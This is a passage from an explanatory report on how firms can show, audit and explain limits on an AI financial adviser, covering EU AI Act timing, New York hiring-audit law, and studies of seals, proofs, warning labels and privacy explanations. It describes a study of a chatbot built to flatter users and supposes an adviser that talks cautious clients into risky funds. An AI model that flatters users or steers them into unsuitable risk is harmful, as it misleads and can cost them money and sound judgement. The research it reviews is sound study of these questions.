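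A public body may be able to look at it on her behalf. Article 77, as amended in 2026, lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documents they need. If necessary, the supervising authority has to request them from the company. Consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective claims under the Act since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from the international law firm A&O Shearman. Both routes require an organisation willing to take up the case.

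The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most general models, also supervises some systems, including those whose underlying model was made by the same company or another company in its group. The office can order access to a system, enter business premises, copy records and appoint outside auditors. When it finds a breach, it must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision, including any penalty, while protecting confidential information. A published decision would give Ana more to rely on than the firm's own statement. But if the firm rents its model from an unrelated developer, a national authority would normally supervise the adviser.

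### What applies now, and what comes later

The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13 and 26. For the listed uses, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For products, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a delay from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed these sections because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

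Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from another law firm, shows the amended Article 113, which sets the dates from which the Act's provisions apply. Everything applies from 2 August 2026 except the parts Article 113 lists separately, and Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, is not among them. Going by the wording, the right to an explanation already applies.

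Article 86 may have little effect yet, for two reasons. First, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a listed use as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Second, the amended Article 111 exempts companies from the Act's rules on high-risk systems if the system was on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. If that date is December 2027, the exemption covers every hiring system in use today, and an employer could keep using an unchanged system after 2027 without having to give rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86.

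The wording doesn't fully settle the question, because parts of Chapter III start on different dates. Despite the exemption, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change. For other systems, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. A developer that replaces the model inside its hiring software would seem to have changed the design, but one that edits a line of instructions might argue that it has not.

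### New York's published bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check each tool every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

The main number in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. This is the same disparate-impact measure as in the example of the bank's loans. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The idea is that job seekers will avoid employers with bad results,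 and that publicity and the risk of lawsuits will push employers towards fairer tools.

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. After the researchers had checked what the students found and written to the employers, they had these totals:

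| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that met the law's requirements as the researchers understood them.

It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the figures don't support that. An employer with no audit on its website might have been in any of these situations:

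1. It used no automated hiring tool.
2. It used one but had not heard of the law.
3. It had decided that the law did not cover its tool.
4. It was still looking for an auditor.
5. It had an audit and had decided not to publish it.
6. It had an audit and sent its notices to candidates by email or post.
7. It had published the documents somewhere that the students did not look.

The first situation is plainly lawful and the fifth is plainly a breach. The third depends on how the employer uses the tool, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score, which an outsider can't observe.

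Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A missing audit is not evidence of a breach, and researchers can't calculate the compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which may be true but which nobody outside could check.

### What readers could learn from the audits

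The students often failed to find the documents in half an hour, even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Employers had put them in page footers, career FAQs and long collections of legal notices. Only 31% of the documents the students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. The students had been trained and knew what they were looking for, so ordinary job seekers would probably do worse.

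The 18 employers had published 13 different reports, mostly tables with very little explanation. Wright and colleagues judged that none gave a job seeker enough information to decide whether to apply. The reports also left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were too small, which the city's rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

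Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but this is weak evidence that the tools are fair. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose that half of 100 audited tools fall below 0.8, and that employers publish 40 of the 50 good results and one of the 50 bad ones. A reader would see 41 audits, and 98% of them would have good results.

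Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer that it risks less money by breaking the disclosure law than by complying.

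In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a much longer search, which took hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits published up to early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, but Local Law 144 doesn't cover every use of it.

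The audits had a more basic problem, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, while another 200 applicants leave the question blank. The published ratio is 45% to 50%, or 0.9. If all 200 were women and the tool advanced 40 of them, the real rate for women is 220 out of 600, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. This doesn't prove that the tools violated it, since including the missing applicants might instead have raised the ratio.

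Results were also hard to track over time. Some employers or auditors posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues finished checking their data, so they had to leave it out. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so anyone who wants to know whether a tool has become fairer has to rely on copies that researchers happened to save.

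### The agency that checked the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

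The 17 are potential violations rather than proven ones. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

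The department relied mainly on complaints, and few people complained. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's public hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most complaints may never reach the department. Job seekers also can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

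It is unclear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely attempts it. The department could have read the 32 published audits more carefully without any special powers.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer technical review of the audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

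### Confidentiality against disclosure

New York's experience gives some support to both sides. Publication did little for job seekers, who could seldom find the audits or use them. This fits Brundage and colleagues' view that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. An expert with full access to the tool could also have tested it directly instead of relying on a table of ratios.

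But publication did let outsiders check the auditors. The Comptroller's staff could compare the department's conclusions with the audits themselves, and Gerchick and colleagues could work out how much the missing data mattered. If employers had sent their audits only to the department, researchers could not have challenged its finding of one problem among 32 companies. Any plan that relies on a regulator to read confidential reports for the public should account for the possibility that the regulator might misread them.

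The reasons for secrecy don't apply equally to everything in an audit. They are strong for model weights, methods of getting around safeguards, and test conversations that an auditor wants to reuse. But the auditor could publish a hash of the test conversations before the audit and release them once it stops using them. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the tests to suit the result.

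Whether to publish the specification is a harder decision. If the firm published its formula for C2, clients' advocates could notice that an identity check in the morning still counts at midnight, but so could a thief. For a short rule like C2, it is better to add a time limit and then publish. That may not work for a filter against dangerous biology questions, because the developer may have no quick fix for the weaknesses that a full description would reveal.

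Other facts would be of very little use to competitors and attackers. The firm could publish the date of the audit, the hash of the system, the auditor's level of access, who paid, how many conversations the auditor tested, and in how many of them the system broke the rule. It could also describe the kinds of clients in the test. Ana might not read any of this, but a consumer group could notice that the test included nobody who had just lost money and ask the firm to add such clients.

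Fear of lawsuits gives employers a large reason to hide bad audit results, and it is hard to address. Lawmakers could remove that reason by barring anyone from using a published audit against the employer that published it, but a rejected applicant might then lose the best evidence of discrimination. A narrower rule could protect only employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool within a set time. Applicants could still sue over what happened before the fix, and some employers would still prefer to publish nothing.

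Lawmakers can also make it easier to tell what a missing audit means. Gerchick and colleagues want a central collection that keeps old audits and uses a standard format. That would make audits easier to find, but an employer missing from the collection could still say that the law doesn't cover its tool. The EU partly addresses this problem for developers. A developer that builds a system for one of the listed uses but concludes that it is not high-risk must still register it in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened these entries, and the developer has to show its reasoning only if an authority asks, but outsiders at least learn that the system exists and that its developer claims an exception. New York could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and the city could investigate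 statements that looked false.

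## Experiments on how people respond to seals, proofs and guarantees

Suppose the firm has a current proof of C1 and says so on its website, just above the button that opens an account. Reading this might change what Ana thinks of the adviser or how much money she gives it, or neither. The researchers who supplied the formula for C1 ran an experiment to test this.

### Four advisers and an imagined inheritance

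Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank's adviser. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each of them met one of four advisers:

- an AI system called FinBot, with no information about any checks;
- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know mainly for testing cars;
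- FinBot with a statement that its correct functioning had been mathematically proven;
- Holger Müller, a human adviser with a certificate from the chamber of industry and commerce.

The descriptions were fairly candid about limits. People who saw the certificate read that it did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, and those who saw the proof read that it did not ensure appropriate working processes. Everyone then answered an adviser's questions about their experience and preferences, saw the same kind of mixed portfolio, and chose an amount to invest.

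| | AI, no assurance | AI, certified | AI, verified | Human, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
| Invested nothing | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Trust did not differ significantly among the three AI versions, and the verified one had the lowest average. Ratings of how dependable the adviser seemed were also nearly identical.

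A proof might make people invest more, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The differences in the amounts invested were not significant either, whether Tausch and colleagues compared the means (p = 0.54) or the rankings (p = 0.42). People's choices varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,000. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect of the proof, compared with no assurance, anywhere from €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The medians seem to suggest that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", the question in the paper's subtitle, but they are fragile here. People favoured round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices near the middle can move a median by thousands.

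Tausch and colleagues also report that people gave the human significantly more than they gave the three AI versions taken together. However, the reported test covers 257 people, the combined size of the human group and the group whose AI came with no assurance, so it may compare only those two groups.

The proof's only clear effect was that people felt they understood the adviser better. They agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works" when FinBot was verified than when it had no assurance. Nobody tested whether they actually understood it better. The study materials did not explain formal verification at length, so some people may have gained confidence without learning much.

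Many participants may also have barely noticed the assurance. The control question was about who had managed their portfolio, not what checks the adviser had passed. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether people had taken in the information and used it.

### After a gain or a loss

Half the participants then read that the adviser had made 10% a year on their investment over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Both texts gave market conditions as one of the reasons.

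Whether people gained or lost had a far larger effect than any assurance. They rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. The gap in trust was 1.25 standard deviations.

Yet a client can learn almost nothing from an investment's result about whether the adviser kept C1. A cautious portfolio can lose 3% a year in a bad market. And if the adviser breaks C1 by putting a cautious client into stocks just before prices rise, the client makes more money and will probably trust the adviser more.

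Tausch and colleagues found no good evidence that a loss did more damage to trust in a verified adviser. They had expected it to, since clients might feel that somebody had broken a promise. The drop in trust varied somewhat across the four advisers (p = 0.038), but no two of them differed significantly, and Holger Müller seemed to lose the most trust. Mistrust and perceived dependability showed no such variation.

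### Seals and the bodies that issue them

Other studies disagree about whether seals raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification most, even though they understood verification seals least of all the kinds they saw.

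*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reported more positive results. In its survey of 302 people, chosen to match the census, labels increased trust and willingness to use AI. Its 12 interviews suggested that labels help most with worries about data, such as privacy.

One explanation for the disagreement is a "tipping point", an idea Wischnewski and colleagues borrowed from research on websites. A seal may raise trust in a system that people somewhat doubt, but add nothing once they already trust it enough. This could be right, but it's hard to test after the fact because researchers can explain almost any null result by saying that trust was already high enough. FinBot scored 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, which seems to leave room for trust to rise.

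*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 professionals about AI labels based on the EU's energy ratings for appliances. They also cared who issued the label, and they disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees liked the labels for making models easier to compare. Their approval is weak evidence about what a seal for C1 would do for Ana, because nearly all of them had practical experience with AI and the labels showed accuracy and energy use rather than limits on behaviour.

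### What people think a seal covers

A seal can raise trust but mislead people who think it covers more than anyone checked. Researchers call this the expectation gap. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave online shops after examining their business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, though the accountants hadn't examined the products. A later study by Kirlappos and others found that people commonly misread such seals and relied on them too much.

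People could make the same mistake about a proof of C1. The proof shows that clients whose answers put them in the risk-averse group get low-risk portfolios. Ana could easily take "mathematically proven" next to an investment product to mean that she won't lose money.

The wording in the robo-adviser experiment would not have corrected her. The main text described "formal guarantees" for FinBot's correct functioning and referred participants to further information below, but it did not name the property that the proof covered. No verifier can prove that an adviser functions correctly in general. If a firm used this text with real clients, the advertisement could mislead them even if the proof were valid.

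### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A firm could also use a label to make people more careful. This might be the only practical option for the rule against talking cautious clients into risky funds, because nobody has a proof that the AI system follows it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, in one of three versions:

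1. The chatbot is AI, not human.
2. It is AI, and may agree with you "even when you are wrong".
3. The same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and both lowered its perceived objectivity by 0.11. With an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, a person who saw the warning would give a lower rating than a person who didn't about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

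The warnings did not significantly change what people concluded about their own conflict. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and their intention to apologise or make amends barely changed.

The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and participants' belief that they were right fell by 0.09, nearly the same amount, though only the first fall is statistically distinguishable from zero. Ibrahim and colleagues had also decided in advance to count an effect on influence as negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four results for the two stronger warnings met that standard, the one for making amends after the third banner. The safest conclusion is that such warnings reduce a flattering chatbot's influence by a small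 amount at best.

They suggest that the warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The banners did not change that feeling. Similarly, a client who reads "this adviser may encourage you to take risks" might agree, think slightly less of the adviser, and still buy the fund.

### Describing differential privacy

The best-studied attempt to explain a mathematical guarantee to lay people concerns differential privacy, which limits how much the results of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. Software keeps to the limit by adding random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how strict the limit is, with smaller values giving more privacy.

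Privacy also depends on where the software adds the noise. In the local version, a person's phone adds it before sending anything, so the company never has the true answer. In the central version, the company collects true answers and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. A thief who breaks into the company's database gets everyone's real data in the central version, but only noisy data in the local one.

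Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, compared ways of describing this in an imagined health app. One kind of description gave the definition. Another gave the consequences, such as whether personal information could leak if somebody broke into the company's database. The third followed the data from the user to the company and on to others. In the last of their four experiments, 540 people read one description and answered questions about it. These are the shares who answered correctly, with the central version first and the local version second:

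| Question about | Definition | Consequences | Path of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 19% / 26% | 87% / 77% | 51% / 78% |
| The company's own employees | 28% / 27% | 41% / 40% | 48% / 76% |
| Other companies | 52% / 32% | 52% / 51% | 59% / 76% |
| The cost to the data's usefulness | 27% / 22% | 14% / 20% | 49% / 55% |

The definition barely helped people work out who could see the data. The description of the consequences helped them a great deal with questions about attackers, but it more or less stated the answer. In the central version, people also read that the company would store the data, yet only 41% answered correctly about the company's employees. People learned what they read but often failed to infer what followed from it.

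They also didn't seem to notice how much they had missed. In an earlier experiment in the same series, only 13% of a different group said the description they read was hard to understand.

The descriptions also affected decisions. When people read definitions, they agreed to share slightly more of their information under the central version than under the local one (54.0% against 49.7%), although the central version protects them less. The names of well-known companies in the text accounted for part of this difference, which disappeared when Xiong and colleagues removed the names. But when people read about consequences, they shared more under the safer local version (58.7% against 52.6%). These figures exclude everyone who failed a final question about the description, which some had seen twice, whereas a real app's users would include people who misunderstood it.

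### Descriptions that companies and newspapers use

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, looked at what happens without that kind of screening. They collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, the press and academic work, and condensed them into six short ones. One called differential privacy the "gold standard" of data protection, and another mentioned that Apple and Uber use it. They then asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records, and showed each person one of the six descriptions or none.

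Each description raised at least one expectation. Participants who read that people incur "almost no risk" by joining the dataset had 2.6 times the odds of believing that a hacker could not get their information. The "gold standard" description, which doesn't explain how the method works, multiplied the odds by 1.9. The belief is false for a typical central system, and most of the original descriptions did not specify which version they covered. This is another case of the expectation gap, produced here by sentences that experts might defend as true.

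None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. People do care about the risks, though. In a separate survey of 1,216 people, those who worried about hackers had three times the odds of sharing if they were told there was no risk of a hack, compared with those told the risk was high. Cummings and colleagues think the descriptions often didn't address the risk that a given reader had in mind. For example, a sentence about hackers does little to reassure someone who worries that the company will sell their data.

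### Explaining epsilon through odds

None of these descriptions gave the value of ε, which determines whether the guarantee provides meaningful protection. Any result must be at most e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. That factor is about 1.6 when ε is 0.5 and about 55 when ε is 4. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues write in *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2024) that many large deployments have ended up with values of ε that give little if any meaningful privacy. A company using such a value can still truthfully advertise differential privacy.

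In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) turned ε into odds that a person could use in a decision. In their scenario, a company asks employees whether they feel supported by their manager. One employee wants to answer no but fears retaliation. The manager already knows that everyone else answered yes, and will see the number of "no" answers with noise added.

The true count is therefore 1 if the employee takes part and 0 if not. If the reported number is above 0.5, the manager's best guess is that the employee said no. If the employee stayed out, noise alone pushes the number that high with probability ½e^(−ε/2), which is 39% when ε is 0.5. If the employee took part, the chance is 61%.

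| ε | Reports in 100 that make the manager suspect the employee, who stayed out | The same, if the employee took part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

With ε at 0.1, taking part hardly changes the risk. With ε at 4, it nearly gives the employee away.

Some of the 963 participants read these odds in a sentence, some saw them with a grid of 100 icons, and others saw five examples of possible reports for each choice instead of the odds. The odds led to better answers about the risk than the sample reports did. Compared with people who read a description without ε, people who saw odds were also more likely to feel they had enough information to decide. But none of the methods made people feel they understood the privacy protection meaningfully better. In the robo-adviser experiment, people felt they understood more, but the researchers didn't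 test whether they did. Together, the two studies give good reason not to judge an explanation by asking readers whether it was clear.

People who were told about ε were more willing to share their data than those who read a description without it, and their willingness fell as the protection got weaker. The description without ε was a weak baseline, because Nanayakkara and colleagues adapted it from one of the definitions that did badly in Xiong and colleagues' test. The second result matters more for explaining a guarantee, because it shows that lay people respond to the guarantee's strength rather than to its name.

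### What carries over to C1 and C2

The most useful lesson for the firm is to state the consequences, including the unwelcome ones, because many readers won't infer them. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects*, give the same advice, that the implications should be explicit and concrete. For C1, the website could say:

- If your answers put you in our cautious group, the adviser will never choose a portfolio above our risk limit.
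- If you tick a higher box by mistake, this protection may not apply to you.
- Your portfolio can still lose money.

The firm would have to test this wording like any other, with questions about cases that the text doesn't mention.

Odds are harder to carry over to the proof of C1. Nanayakkara and colleagues could calculate theirs because the standard definition of differential privacy includes a number, and because they fixed what the manager knew. The proof of C1 has no such number. It holds for every client in the specified range. The remaining doubt is about whether the questionnaire identifies cautious people and whether the firm is still using the version that somebody checked, and nobody can honestly express that doubt as odds like "7 in 100".

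The firm found no violations in 3,000 test conversations, so the violation rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Clients would find that figure easy to understand, but it holds only for conversations like the ones in the test, so precise odds could give people more confidence than the evidence supports.

The person's choice is also different. The employee decides once whether to answer a survey, with odds that compare the two options, whereas Ana relies on the adviser for years while the firm keeps changing it. C2 also protects her even if she never opens the app and Ben is talking to the adviser, so an on-screen explanation won't reach her when it matters.

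Specialists also need to know exactly what a guarantee covers. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts about what a label for differential privacy should disclose. The experts agreed that it should state ε and the "unit of privacy", which is what the guarantee protects, such as all of a person's data or only one day of it. In one data release, a confusing statement about the unit led researchers in the field to believe that the guarantee was weaker than claimed. For C1, the equivalent details would be the range of answers, the risk limit and the version of the system. Ana may never read them, but a consumer group would need them to check the firm's simpler sentence.

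### Higher trust or calibrated trust

Many of these studies count an increase in trust as a success, which is the right measure for a company that wants customers but a poor one for the customers themselves. Suppose one firm has a sound proof, another has bought a meaningless seal, and half of all customers trust each firm. After the firms publish the proof and the seal online, 70% trust each of them. Average trust has risen by 20 points, but customers are no better at telling the firms apart. If instead a better explanation moves trust to 70% for the firm with the proof and 30% for the other, average trust is still 50%, and a study that measured only the average would report that the explanation had failed.

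An experiment can detect calibrated trust only if it includes systems that deserve different amounts of trust. The robo-adviser experiment did not include a FinBot with a worthless seal, so even if the proof had raised trust, people might have been responding to an official-looking picture rather than to the proof. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so lower trust was appropriate, but the same banner might have lowered trust in an honest chatbot just as much.

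The differential privacy studies come closer, because Xiong and colleagues compared a stronger guarantee with a weaker one and Nanayakkara and colleagues varied ε. Two other studies apply the idea to AI. Researchers often borrow trust questionnaires from other fields without knowing whether they work for AI, so Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) examined two common ones by showing trustworthy and untrustworthy AI to 1,485 people. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) object to general trust ratings that have no link to how well a system performs. In their incentivised study, 418 people, representative of the UK population, judged 15 cases with help from an AI system that classifies skin lesions. They separated what people had been led to expect from the performance people then saw.

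In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers define and measure trust calibration in different ways. Schlicker's team prefers to ask first how accurately people judge a system's trustworthiness. For C1, that would mean asking clients what the adviser can and cannot do to them and comparing their answers with the specification.

The settings of these experiments are another reason for caution. Participants in the robo-adviser study could not lose any money, and the employee with the vindictive manager was fictional. Ibrahim and colleagues used real conflicts but recorded only what people intended to do about them. People with their own savings at stake might read the page about the proof more carefully, or might ignore it and ask a friend instead.

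Most participants also saw only one label, and saw it only once. TÜV's reputation comes from decades of car inspections, but the public has no such history with "mathematically verified". A single session can't show how people would respond to that label after ten years of seeing which verified products failed. No one in the robo-adviser study saw a verified and an unverified adviser side by side, as a client choosing between firms might. Most of the samples came from websites where people are paid to take studies. These people are used to reading instructions on a screen, so even the low scores for definitions may overstate how well the general public would do.

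A better test of a seal for C1 would have clients choose between two advisers, one with a sound proof and one with an empty seal, and invest real money over several months. Before clients had made or lost any money, the researchers would ask them what they thought each seal covered. They would then count how many clients had picked the adviser that kept C1 and how many had just picked the one that made money.

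## Explanations and records that affected people can check and contest

A seal covers all clients, so even a deserved one gives Ana no information about her own portfolio. To check whether the adviser treated her as a cautious investor, she needs to see what it recorded about her and which rule it applied.

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, surveyed research on "assurances", meaning any property or behaviour of an automated system that raises or lowers a user's trust in it, including proofs, certificates, explanations and even a sticker that reads "trust me". Israelsen found that only a few researchers in formal methods at the time considered how to communicate their results to users. The survey's main example is a robot assistant for hospitals that translated instructions in ordinary English into temporal logic. The software built a controller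 guaranteed to follow the instructions if it could, and otherwise the robot explained which instructions caused the problem. It gave no explanation when it succeeded, so a user whose instructions the software had mistranslated might never have found out.

Israelsen also complained that designers mostly offered the explanations they thought users needed, without testing them. The robo-adviser and differential privacy experiments have since tested explanations of mathematical guarantees on lay people. But those explanations described a system in general, and participants could not use them to check decisions about themselves.

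Current transparency practices still seem to serve users less well than developers. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 developers and 56 people who work on policy. Only 28% of users said that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of developers and 49% of the policy group. All three groups wanted much the same things from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. The samples were not random, and the researchers found most of the policy group through personal contacts, but the gap between users and developers is large.

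### A transparency level for each audience

The engineering association IEEE has a standard, IEEE 7001, that sets separate transparency requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which the IEEE later ratified, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). Each audience has its own scale from 0 to 5. In shortened form, these are the draft's levels for robots:

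| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
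| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 for users to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. A chatbot can now answer both questions fluently, but the standard counts only honest information as transparency. For C1, the firm can answer "what would you do if I had ticked the next box?" without a language model, just by running the toy adviser again with the other answer.

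A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so the firm could comply by keeping logs for investigators while giving its clients nothing. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and they want assessors to state the level for each audience. Assessors check only whether the system has the required feature, so a system could reach a high level for users without anyone measuring how much those users understand.

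### Students who could check what a proof was about

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, studied people using verified results that they could partly check for themselves. LeanSide is a tool for mathematics students who can't write formal proofs. It works in four steps:

1. The student writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. Language models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it.
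3. Lean checks the result.
4. Another language model, which never sees the student's text, translates the Lean version back into ordinary language. A verified step gets a green mark.

The student can then compare the statement that Lean checked with what they meant. This matters because the translation can change the meaning. Experts found such changes in 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the software had silently corrected a small mistake, so Lean checked the corrected step instead of the one the student had written.

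The study analyzed sessions with 23 students in a linear algebra course. When LeanSide marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident. One who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 was just surprised. Confidence rose substantially as students checked that each step matched what they had meant. Most did not find it useful to read the Lean code itself, though they liked knowing it was there.

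The students were good at this comparison. They agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. But they looked first at steps with error messages, and in three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because it had a green mark.

The study had no control group, and its participants were unusually well prepared to judge whether two mathematical statements mean the same thing. Most clients couldn't do that with the formula for C1. But Ana can decide without mathematics whether "I want to avoid losses" describes her, and the firm can't check that part of C1 without her.

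One student learned from code comments that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero. C1 can also hold trivially. If the firm left a cautious client out of the risk-averse group and bought them a risky portfolio, the message "C1: passed" would still be true.

### A notice for one decision

Suppose Ana ticks "I want to avoid losses", which the firm records as 0.2, and says she can leave her money invested for ten years, which it records as 0.5. The toy adviser returns a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The firm could send her this notice:

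> This notice explains the check we ran on your new portfolio (14 July, 10:15, record 58213, adviser version 7). If your answers put you in our cautious group, we will not buy you a portfolio with a risk score of 0.7 or more, on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 2 (highest). You are in that group because you chose "I want to avoid losses" and said you could leave the money for ten years. Before buying, a separate program compared your portfolio's score with the limit. Your score was 0.4, so the purchase went ahead. We don't know whether your answers are right for you or whether you could afford a loss, and we did not check anything our chat assistant said about other investments. Your portfolio can still lose money. If an answer is wrong, you can correct it in the app or by phone, and we will run the check again. If you had chosen the next answer, "I accept average risk", the limit would not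 have applied and your score would have been 0.8. You can dispute this decision by quoting the record number, and a member of staff who can reverse it will reply within ten days.

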